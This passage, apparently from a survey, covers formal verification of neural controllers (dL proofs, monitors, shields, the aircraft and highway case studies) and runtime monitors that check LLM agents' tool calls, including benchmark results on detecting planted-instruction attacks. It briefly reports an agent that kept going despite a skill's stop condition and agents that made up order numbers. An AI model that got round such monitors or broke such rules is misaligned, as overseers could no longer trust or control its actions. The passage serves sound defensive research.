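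With air resistance, v′ = −b − cv² for some c ≥ 0. The solution involves tangents and logarithms, but the proof only needs the new rate of change of e, which is 2cv³. This is never negative while the train moves forwards, so e never decreases.

Looking at the rate of change is sometimes not enough. If p′ = −p, then p shrinks towards 0 but never reaches it. The condition p > 0 is therefore an invariant, although p is falling all the time. Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, an overview from Platzer's group, lists two techniques for harder cases:

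- A differential cut proves one fact about the motion and then uses it to prove another.
- A differential ghost adds a variable that exists only for the proof. Here, a ghost y with y′ = y/2 makes p·y² constant. If y starts at 1/√p, the product is always 1, so p must stay positive.

With these techniques, dL can prove or disprove that any given formula of real arithmetic is an invariant of a polynomial differential equation. As with loops, somebody still has to propose the invariant.

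### A car that must stay at a positive position

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces its method with a simple car. The car has a position p on a line, and its controller sets the velocity v directly. The controller runs at least once every T seconds, and p must stay above 0.

```
ctrl    v := ∗ ; ?(p + Tv > 0) ; t := 0
move    {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}
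claim   T > 0, p > 0 ⊢ [(ctrl ; move)∗] p > 0
```

The controller may pick any velocity that would leave the car at a positive position after T seconds. The clock t then starts at 0, and the car moves until the controller runs again, which happens no later than t = T.

The loop rule works with the invariant T > 0 ∧ p > 0. This holds at the start and implies the claim, so only the step goal takes any work. T never changes, and once the rules have dealt with "ctrl", the goal for p is:

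```
T > 0, p > 0, p + Tv > 0, t = 0 ⊢ [p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T] p > 0
```

Consider the quantity p + (T − t)v, the position the car will have when the clock reaches T. As the car moves, p changes at the rate v and (T − t)v changes at the rate −v, so the sum stays constant. It starts at p + Tv, which is positive, so it remains positive. That fact is a differential cut, and two cases complete the proof:

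- If v ≥ 0, p never falls, so it stays above 0.
- If v < 0, then (T − t)v is at most 0, because t ≤ T. So p is at least as large as p + (T − t)v, which is positive.

If T = 0.5 s and p = 2 m, a velocity of −3 m/s passes the test, because 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5. A velocity of −5 m/s fails, because 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −0.5. If the car drives at −3 m/s for the full half second, it reaches 0.5 m, and the controller must then choose a velocity above −1 m/s. The car can keep approaching 0 but never reaches it.

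The program "ctrl" is a control envelope, an abstract controller that allows every action proved safe without choosing among them. The refund agent's "approve" has the same form, since it accepts any amount that passes the check. An envelope must also permit at least one action in every state that satisfies the invariant, because a box formula is trivially true of a controller with no permitted action. The program "ctrl" meets this requirement because v = 0 always passes its test.

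### From the envelope to a monitor

A real controller is a piece of code or a neural network, not the program "ctrl". ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, turns a proved envelope into a formula that a computer can check for each decision. The formula has to be true exactly when the envelope has a run from the old values to the new ones. With p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the new values, the rules of dL remove the program step by step:

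```
⟨v := ∗ ; ?(p + Tv > 0) ; t := 0⟩ (p⁺ = p ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = t)
∃v (p + Tv > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = 0)
p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0
```

The last line is the monitor formula. The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that passes the test, and reset the clock. Checking these conditions takes one multiplication, one addition and a few comparisons.

Prebet and colleagues describe three uses for such a formula. Suppose that at p = 2 a network assigns a probability of 60% to −5 m/s, 30% to −3 m/s and 10% to 0 m/s.

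The simplest use of the monitor is to override the network. For example, if the network outputs −5 m/s, the monitor rejects it and a fallback controller sets the velocity to 0. The tool VeriPhy generates the monitor's code and a proof that the code, including its machine arithmetic, is correct.

Shielding restricts the network to permitted actions and takes the one the network rates highest, here −3 m/s. This changes the network's behaviour less than a fallback does. Developers can also shield a network during training, so that it learns without trying unsafe actions. Justified Speculative Control, the version that Prebet and colleagues use, normally also checks that the surroundings behave as the model describes.

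The third use is to check the network before deployment. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, requires a proof that in every state of the invariant the network's output satisfies the monitor formula. For the car, this means

p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0.

The network in the example fails because its preferred action at p = 2 is −5 m/s. A network that outputs v⁺ = −1.5p passes with T = 0.5, since p − 0.75p is positive whenever p is. One that outputs −3p fails at every positive p, since p − 1.5p is negative.

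If a network passes, the envelope allows everything it does, so the network refines the envelope and inherits its proof for unlimited time. It can then run without a monitor, which helps when there is no obvious fallback. The link to the envelope is essential because checking a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole control system remains safe over time, as *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automatic drug delivery, points out.

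### Checking a network for aircraft collision avoidance

The monitor formula is harder to check for most vehicles than for the simple car, because stopping distances and flight paths involve squares and products, and most tools for verifying neural networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues found a way to check such formulas for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units output 0, the whole network is a linear function.

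Their procedure, Mosaic, works in three stages:

1. It encloses the curved conditions between linear ones and splits the possible inputs into regions.
2. An existing tool searches each region for inputs where the network might break the linear conditions.
3. Every hit lies in an area where the network is linear, so a solver can check that area against the original curved condition and discard false alarms.

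The number of queries depends heavily on how the inputs are split. For aircraft, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a simpler method could have produced up to 39 trillion.

The main test used published neural networks for vertical collision avoidance. They imitate ACAS X, a system that the US aviation authority is developing to advise pilots when another aircraft comes too close. Each network has six layers of 45 units and outputs one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The previous advisory determines which network is used next. An earlier project had proved an envelope for ACAS X safe in dL, so Teuber and colleagues only had to check the networks against it.

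| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
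| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

A counterexample region is a set of inputs on which the network is linear and some of its advice is unsafe. In one of these regions, the pilot has been told to climb, and the network's advice then changes to a steep descent. The two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later, although other advice would have prevented it.

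The two safe results cover only cases where the other aircraft flies level, and they leave out the advice "clear of conflict". Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well in a partial search that let the other aircraft climb or descend. The system also switches between networks as the advice changes, so two safe networks don't make the whole system safe.

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 units each. Earlier work on safety over unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 units in similar settings. In the worst case, verification time doubles with each additional unit. Language models have billions of parameters, so nobody can check one this way. Other tools can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but they examine only a tiny part of the input space, such as small changes to a single image.

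### A highway simulator with the wrong brakes

Prebet and colleagues used the monitor in all three ways on a highway case study set for a 2025 conference. A neural network drives a car behind another in a single lane, and at each decision the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates.

The envelope compares stopping distances, assuming that the network's car brakes with only its minimum force and the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, and the network's car can brake at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at up to 5 m/s². The network's car then needs up to 50 metres to stop and the front car at least 40, so braking is enough if the gap is more than 10 metres plus the length of a car. If the network's car keeps its speed and the network can't react again for a second, the car travels another 20 metres before braking, so the gap must be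 more than 30 metres plus a car length. A proof in KeYmaera X shows that this kind of envelope prevents collisions however long the trip lasts.

The networks supplied with the case study used different actions from the ones in its written specification. Their "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate after "brake", because its new target would be 15 m/s. A proof that braking is safe doesn't apply to such an action, so Prebet and colleagues trained two new networks that controlled the acceleration directly.

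| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in normal simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The simulations that produced these crashes started in the counterexample regions, so the counts don't show how often each network would crash on a typical trip. The second check also included up to five cars instead of two.

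Braking could have avoided all 538 of the first network's crashes in normal traffic. The simulator's front cars rarely braked hard, so the network had seldom encountered situations where braking matters most. In 1,000 runs that started from states inside the safety envelope, with a front car that braked hard, the network crashed 996 times. With either the overriding monitor or the shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

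This tested prototypes as well as the theory. The monitor was a Python program that lacked the proof about its code that VeriPhy provides. Prebet and colleagues also had to relax the check that would normally have switched off the shield whenever the simulator departed from the model, because this happened so often.

The second network was trained with a front car that often made emergency stops, and it was reduced to 32 units to make it easier to verify. It completed 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking front car without a crash, but verification found thousands of situations that the tests had missed in which it crashes.

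Some of the crashes came from the simulator itself. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 with hard braking, the car crashed even if it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. The simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and the crashes under immediate braking disappeared when the steps were shorter. In almost all of these cases, the network's own decision still caused a crash.

When the model and the simulator disagreed, Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct because it followed the written specification. They acknowledge that in other projects the model could be wrong instead.

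### Joining the two proofs

A VerSAILLE result combines a proof about the physics in KeYmaera X with a check of the network by a different tool. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pen-and-paper argument joined the two. Neither tool will detect a condition copied incorrectly from one to the other.

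Their remedy is a language called Vehicle, in which the developer writes the condition on the network once. Vehicle translates it for the training software, the network verifier and a general-purpose proof assistant. Their running example is a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step the network receives the latest sensor reading s₁ and the previous one s₀, and outputs a change of velocity c. The condition is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

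|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

The condition mentions only the network's inputs and output, so a network verifier can check it. In the proof about the car, the next position differs from c + 2s₁ − s₀ by at most 1.75, of which 1 comes from the wind and 0.75 from sensor error, which counts twice for s₁. Together with the condition, this means the next position is less than 3 units from the centre of the road, and the next reading less than 3.25. The condition then applies again at the following step, so by induction these bounds hold for a trip of any length.

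Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four proof assistants. They also used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. This makes the link between the two proofs more trustworthy, but the network verifier still limits how large the network can be.

### What the alternatives assume

Other methods give up some part of this guarantee in exchange for larger networks or less prior knowledge.

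| Method | What must be known | Guarantee | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the network in advance | The equations of motion and a proved envelope | Safe for unlimited time, without a monitor | The size of the network |
| Monitor or fixed shield | The same, plus a fallback action | Safe for unlimited time while the monitor runs | The envelope, which may be too cautious |
| Adaptive shield | The form of the equations and the distribution of measurement errors | Safe with a chosen probability | The expert work of writing and proving the model |
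| Shield learned from data | Limits on how irregular the motion and how large the noise can be | Violations stay below a chosen probability | The number of state variables |
| Learned barrier function | The equations of motion | Some safe action always exists | The size of the barrier network and the number of state variables |
| Step-by-step simulation of all possible states | The equations of motion and the network | Safe for a fixed time | The length of that time |

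The last method calculates, step by step, every state that the car and its network could reach together. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses this method and defines safety over a fixed number of steps. This requires no invariant, but it doesn't show that a cruise control stays safe on trips that last longer than those steps.

Monitors and shields don't depend on the network's internals, so its size doesn't matter. But a fixed envelope must allow for the worst case. If the brakes might be worn, the envelope must be strict enough for worn brakes, even when the actual brakes are new. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that become less restrictive as the system gathers data about its own behaviour. In one example, a train commanded to accelerate at u actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The envelope contains bounds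 on these two numbers, and an expert proves it safe for any correct bounds. As the train runs, measurements narrow the bounds and the shield permits more actions.

The measurements are noisy, so a bound can only be correct with a certain probability. Suppose each measurement of φ has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². A bound based on a single measurement then needs a margin of about 0.48 m/s² to keep the risk of error at one in a million. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to about 0.05 m/s². The total probability of failure has a fixed limit, and each new bound uses up part of it. When the limit is reached, the bounds stop changing but remain in force.

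The learning system must choose which measurements to use before seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones, which would make the bounds too optimistic. The guarantee also depends on the real train following the equation for some values of θ and φ. If the track is icy and the brakes respond in a way the equation cannot describe, more measurements will not correct the model.

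In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) build a shield without equations for the system's motion. They estimate the motion from recorded data, divide the possible states into a finite number of regions, and calculate how likely each action is to lead from one region to another. The shield then removes every action whose risk could be too high. They assume that the noise is bounded, because unbounded noise would eventually push the system out of any bounded region. They demonstrated the method on a simulated spacecraft with six state variables. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables, and dividing each of six variables into ten intervals gives a million regions.

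A control barrier function is another way to describe an invariant. It assigns each state a number B that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at or above 0, some available action must keep B from falling faster than a set limit, which shrinks to zero as B approaches 0. For the simple car, B can be p. If the limit is αp for some constant α, the car's velocity must be at least −αp. With α = 1/T, this is almost exactly the envelope's test, and at p = 2 and T = 0.5 both have a threshold of −4 m/s.

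For more complicated systems, developers often train a neural network to serve as B. The network may be wrong somewhere, so they have to verify it over the whole state space, which limits how large the network can be. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact reasoning about the network with linear upper and lower bounds on its value and slope. The method calculates these bounds over small regions and splits any region where the bounds are inconclusive. In the paper's experiments, the method verified larger networks than the best existing methods based on exact solvers.

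They verify the barrier, not the controller. A valid barrier shows that a safe action exists in each state, but a filter still has to make the controller take one. The theory also assumes that the controller can adjust its action continuously. With α = 4, for example, p is a valid barrier for the simple car, and at p = 2 it permits a velocity of −8 m/s. The car never reaches 0 if the controller slows it continuously as p shrinks, but if the controller reacts only every half second, the car can be at −2 m before its velocity changes.

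## Rules for agents built on language models

Nobody can check a language model's computation the way researchers checked the aircraft networks, but it is easier to check the tool calls of an agent that works through software. The agent affects the outside world only through these calls, which are structured requests such as refund(order = 17, amount = 40). An ordinary program carries out each call, so another program can inspect the call first.

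A specification for such an agent therefore covers which tool calls it may make, with which arguments and in which order. It doesn't need to cover how the network arrived at a call, just as the refund proof held for any amount the model might pick. But an agent that follows every rule about tool calls can still tell a customer something false, unless the specification treats messages as events too.

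Rules need to cover the order of calls because many violations consist of calls that are individually harmless. For example, a refund is a violation only if the agent issues it without first getting confirmation.

### A refund rule, event by event

Take the rule "no refund without prior confirmation for the same order". For one order o, it reads as follows in linear temporal logic on finite traces:

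(¬refund(o) U confirm(o)) ∨ □¬refund(o)

This uses De Giacomo and Vardi's "until", which requires the confirmation to happen at some point. The part after ∨ permits orders that the agent never refunds. With an operator ⧫ for "at some earlier step", the same rule is □(refund(o) → ⧫confirm(o)).

Suppose a session has four events, and the monitor evaluates the formula for orders 17 and 18 after each one:

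| Event | Order 17 | Order 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. confirm(17) | satisfied for good | satisfied so far |
| 2. refund(17) | satisfied for good | satisfied so far |
| 3. refund(18) | satisfied for good | violated for good |
| 4. confirm(18) | satisfied for good | violated for good |

After event 1, order 17 has its confirmation, so its "until" stays satisfied whatever happens later. Before event 3, order 18 satisfies the formula only because the agent hasn't refunded it. The refund in event 3 makes both halves of the "until" false for order 18, so the confirmation in event 4 comes too late. If a monitor blocks event 3, no money moves, and the agent can request the refund again after event 4.

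Without the order number, the formula □(refund → ⧫confirm) would accept all four events, because the confirmation of order 17 would also count for order 18. Even with order numbers, the formula permits two refunds of order 17 after one confirmation, so a shop that wants a new confirmation for each refund needs a stricter rule.

### Rules that a particular action triggers

AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for agents, has three parts to each rule: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a reaction. The refund rule might look like this:

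```
rule @confirm_refund
trigger refund
check !confirmed_for_this_order
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the trigger occurs and every condition is true, the rule counts as violated and the monitor carries out the reaction, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, take a different action, or have the language model reconsider.

This gives the rule as a whole an exact meaning, but somebody has to write "confirmed_for_this_order" as a Python function. The function can search the agent's history, but the language has no operators for "before" or "until". The rule therefore requires an earlier confirmation of the same order only if the Python code checks for one.

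Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

- **Programming:** On RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky programming requests, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333. Leaving out two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw, that is 91%. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless.
- **Robotics:** On SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category without rules and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
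- **Driving:** In eight scenarios that had led to collisions, traffic violations or a stuck car, every run with the rules passed.

The rules added only milliseconds.

### Rules as formulas for a solver

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, builds order into the language. Its rules use the forms Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists, and each has a fixed translation into first-order logic. The refund rule is

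```
Before(refund(order = o), True, confirm(order = p), o == p)
```

and its translation, with t and u for positions in the trace, is

∀t (tool(t) = refund → ∃u (u < t ∧ tool(u) = confirm ∧ order(u) = order(t))).

Rules can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and look up facts in a database, such as which card paid for an order. They can't refer to the next step.

Before each call, a solver receives the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call, and searches for a continuation that satisfies the rules. It finds none at event 3 above, because neither earlier event confirms order 18. Under a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", the solver accepts the call that opens the file, because the agent may still close it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds a marker that no more calls will follow, and the check fails if the file is still open.

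Agent-C also intervenes while the language model is writing. If the developer has access to the model's token probabilities, Agent-C can discard a forbidden call and resume from the point where the call began. If the model is available only through a company's API, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, resuming cut output tokens by up to 54%. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the agent gets an error message instead of a call.

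Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the rules before a call, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows. Here "satisfies" means that a permitted continuation exists, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever close the file. A session that ends with the file open ends in an error state. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime, an assumption that failed in the refund race.

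Agent-C was evaluated on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline, in which another language model plays the customer. The baselines were an agent without checks, AgentSpec, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent follows a written policy.

| Model and check | Shop: no violation | Shop: completed, no violation | Airline: no violation | Airline: completed, no violation |
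|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

The 100% is expected from the theorem, so the completion figures are more informative. Completion was higher with Agent-C than without checks in every comparison, although AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better ones. An average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without checks.

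*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and tools from third parties. It turns every call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status, and a short record of the output, so reading a file is the same kind of event whether the agent used a shell command or a special tool.

The rule language has six forms, including absence, precedence and response, with a more general notation for anything they don't cover. In simplified notation, the refund rule is

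```
prec(refund with order = x, confirm with order = x)
```

where the shared x means that both events must concern the same order. Since the trace is finite, VIGIL can replace "for every event" with a list of conditions, one for each event. The condition for event 3 is that event 1 or event 2 confirms order 18. The solver receives the recorded facts and these conditions in one query per rule. If they contradict each other, the agent has broken the rule, and the solver returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts. Here that set contains only the condition for event 3, so the operator learns which call to block.

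This method assumes that anything missing from the log didn't happen, which is correct only if the log is complete. Prohibitions and preconditions can block a call immediately, but VIGIL waits until the end of the run to check obligations that a later step could fulfil.

Li and colleagues labelled 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with a language model that read the whole run, and with Progent, a system of permissions for individual tool calls.

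| Method | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The team selected these runs for the kind of rules VIGIL was built to check. VIGIL found 99.3% of violations and the judge 99.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads, where a single action usually reveals the violation. Because all these runs were recordings, the results measure detection, not how many tasks an agent would complete with VIGIL in place. VIGIL added an average of 4.4 seconds per run. The solver's check took 0.27 seconds of that, and most of the rest was spent by a language model translating the skill's documentation into rules.

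Li and colleagues also monitored 216 runs with published skills and confirmed 34 of 44 alerts. In one case, a skill from the software company Databricks required agents to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date. The agent continued even though its check had not confirmed a suitable version.

### Separating assumptions from guarantees

An agent can break a rule because something around it failed. If a shop's policy service sends the wrong refund limit, an agent that respects that limit isn't at fault for the overpayment. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, handle this with contracts, which engineers already use for physical systems. A contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds:

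```
assume       □ limit_is_valid
guarantee    □(refund → amount ≤ limit)
```

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, blocks a call if either formula has become permanently false, and records which one. The contract stays active while a promised response is outstanding, but if the session ends without the response, the agent has failed. For safety properties, they prove that checking a live run and checking its recording give the same result, provided the assumption holds.

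Both formulas are in linear temporal logic on finite traces, and ContrAgent compiles each contract into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state at each event. No solver or language model runs during the check. But the logic can't quantify over order numbers, so the comparison has to go into an atom, such as "the order number in this call equals the stored one". Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent is competitive with language-model judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks, and that its delay per call is orders of magnitude shorter.

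| System | What a rule consists of | Check before a call | Main gap in expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Trigger, conditions, reaction | Run the conditions as code | No operators for order |
| Agent-C | Ordered calls with data and database lookups | Search for a permitted continuation | No "next step" |
| VIGIL | Temporal forms over typed events | Compare each rule with the recorded facts | Nothing outside the log |
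| ContrAgent | Assumption and guarantee | Move an automaton one step | No quantifiers over data |

Obtaining the rules still takes human work. *Soteria* (2026) reports a few hours for each benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking generated output.

### Blocking violations and finishing tasks

A single study produced the finding mentioned earlier that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely and correctly in most settings. The survey by Dantas and colleagues gives this finding the lowest grade of certainty. In the study, *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on τ-bench, for 2,970 runs in all. The same language model chose the actions and judged them against the written policy, so the verifier was not a formal monitor.

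| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking can't have caused the low rate. The study does show that blocking barely helped these agents, while planning and verification together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a permitted alternative.

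The 94% is the share of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals that the verifier stopped in the shop. But in 20.9% of that model's shop runs with the verifier, the agent completed the task and broke a rule on the way. The system accepted an action after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs across the whole study, and one of those succeeded. The verifier must therefore have let most of these violations through. They were largely made-up customer or order numbers, which a separate audit program caught afterwards.

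Other studies found that checks increase the number of completed tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) puts four small programs, called gates, in front of the tools in the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each gate checks a proposed change against the database and one policy rule, and returns a reason if it rejects the change.

| Check | Benchmark and model | Completed without it | Completed with it |
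|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Gates | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench shop, Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench airline, GPT-5 | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| AgentSpec | SafeAgentBench, safe tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |

The Agent-C rows count only tasks completed without a violation. Reddy and colleagues found the gain for GPT-4o mini again in a second experiment with three times as many runs, but they didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment.

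A gate can help with the airline tasks because the airline's tools carry out a forbidden cancellation without any error message. The agent gets no sign of its mistake, and the wrong entry in the database makes the task fail. A gate prevents the wrong entry and lets the agent try again. On the 26 tasks where a gate ever fired for GPT-4o mini, completion rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Gates added little in the shop, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which also measured gates on τ²-bench, found no significant effect.

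Model size alone doesn't explain the contrast with Sah and colleagues' results, since Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of their models. Agent-C's checker used exact rules, while Sah and colleagues' used a language model's judgement, but the two studies also had different simulated customers and different definitions of a violation. A fair comparison would change only the checker.

### One run, two logs

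Every check so far takes a log as given, but a designer has to decide how a run becomes a log. Barke and Murali illustrate the problem with a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. Suppose an agent acquires a file and hands the work to a subagent. The log can place the first agent's release at the handover or at the end of the subagent's work:

| Log A | Log B |
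|---|---|
| main agent acquires file | main agent acquires file |
| main agent releases file | subagent acquires file |
| subagent acquires file | subagent releases file |
| subagent releases file | main agent releases file |

Log A satisfies the rule and log B breaks it, although both describe the same run. The refund rule has the same problem. If the agent requests a refund, the customer confirms a second later, and the payment goes out a second after that, the verdict depends on whether the log records the refund at the request or at the payment.

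A log can also leave out information the monitor needs. Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the right answer from its log if and only if any two runs with the same log have the same right answer. A log without order numbers fails this test for the refund rule. Removing events that seem irrelevant can also change the answer. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events, deleting routine diagnostics from the log can make an old approval look recent.

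In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitor for a first-order temporal logic with time limits. Their five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data, moving money or sending files out.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
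| Successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Attacks in STAC, a set of multi-step attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the rule "no transfer without approval" flagged every transfer, which a list of keywords could do as well. Two other monitors flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, which suggests that the problem was in the logs rather than the monitors. The keywords used to sort tool calls into types also affected the results. A first version mistook some harmless read-only calls for approvals or payments, and correcting this raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

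Since these were recordings, the experiment blocked no calls and did not measure task completion. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls. They propose a standard log format with twelve fields to make rules about history worth checking.

### Atoms that a model judges

A complete log isn't always enough to determine whether an atom is true. For the rule "never send a confidential document outside the company", the call includes the recipient's address, but a language model may have to decide whether the document is confidential. As with graphic images, sending a confidential document that the model misses satisfies the specification. If the model misses 2% of confidential documents and the agent tries to send 1,000 of them outside the company, about 20 will be sent without the monitor reporting a violation.

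A model may also label the same document differently at different times, so checking the same trace twice can produce different verdicts. A designer can avoid this by having the model label each document once and storing the label in the log. This makes the checks repeatable but doesn't correct wrong labels.

Barke and Murali describe another existing approach, in which a language model writes a program that evaluates the atom. People can read and test such a program, and it gives the same answer each time. For example, one of AgentSpec's rules for robots stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops. This works for household objects, but a list of words is a poor test of whether a document is confidential. ContrAgent allows only deterministic atoms, and Kekatos and colleagues say their method does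 not cover rules about the meaning of free text.

Deterministic atoms can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited the rejections of each of their four gates separately and found that one gate was right only 5% of the time. The cancellation gate, by contrast, was right all 161 times it fired and produced nearly all of the improvement.

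## Whether the specification says what was meant

The refund rule in the previous section permits two refunds after one confirmation, so a monitor can enforce it without error while the shop pays customers twice. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification matches what people want, and in this example only validation failed.

No proof can complete the validation. A proof relates formulas to other formulas, so to prove that a specification S matches the shop's intention, someone would first have to write the intention as a formula I and then prove S ↔ I, which would leave open whether I matches the intention. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) states that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

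The user may not have decided what the request means either. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps one copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. Both are easy to specify exactly, and there is no logical reason to prefer one. If the user rejects an output that a specification requires, the specification is wrong, but approving a few outputs doesn't show that it is right for other inputs.

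### Faults that a proof can hide

A rule holds vacuously if its condition never occurs. Suppose the refund tool appears in the log as "refund", but the author of the rule writes

□(refund_issued → ⧫confirm).

No event is named "refund_issued", so the implication is true at every step, and the monitor reports no violations however many unconfirmed refunds go out.

Other specifications leave out part of the requirement. An obvious specification of sorting is that each element of the output b is at most as large as the next:

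∀i (0 ≤ i ∧ i + 1 < length(b) → b[i] ≤ b[i+1]).

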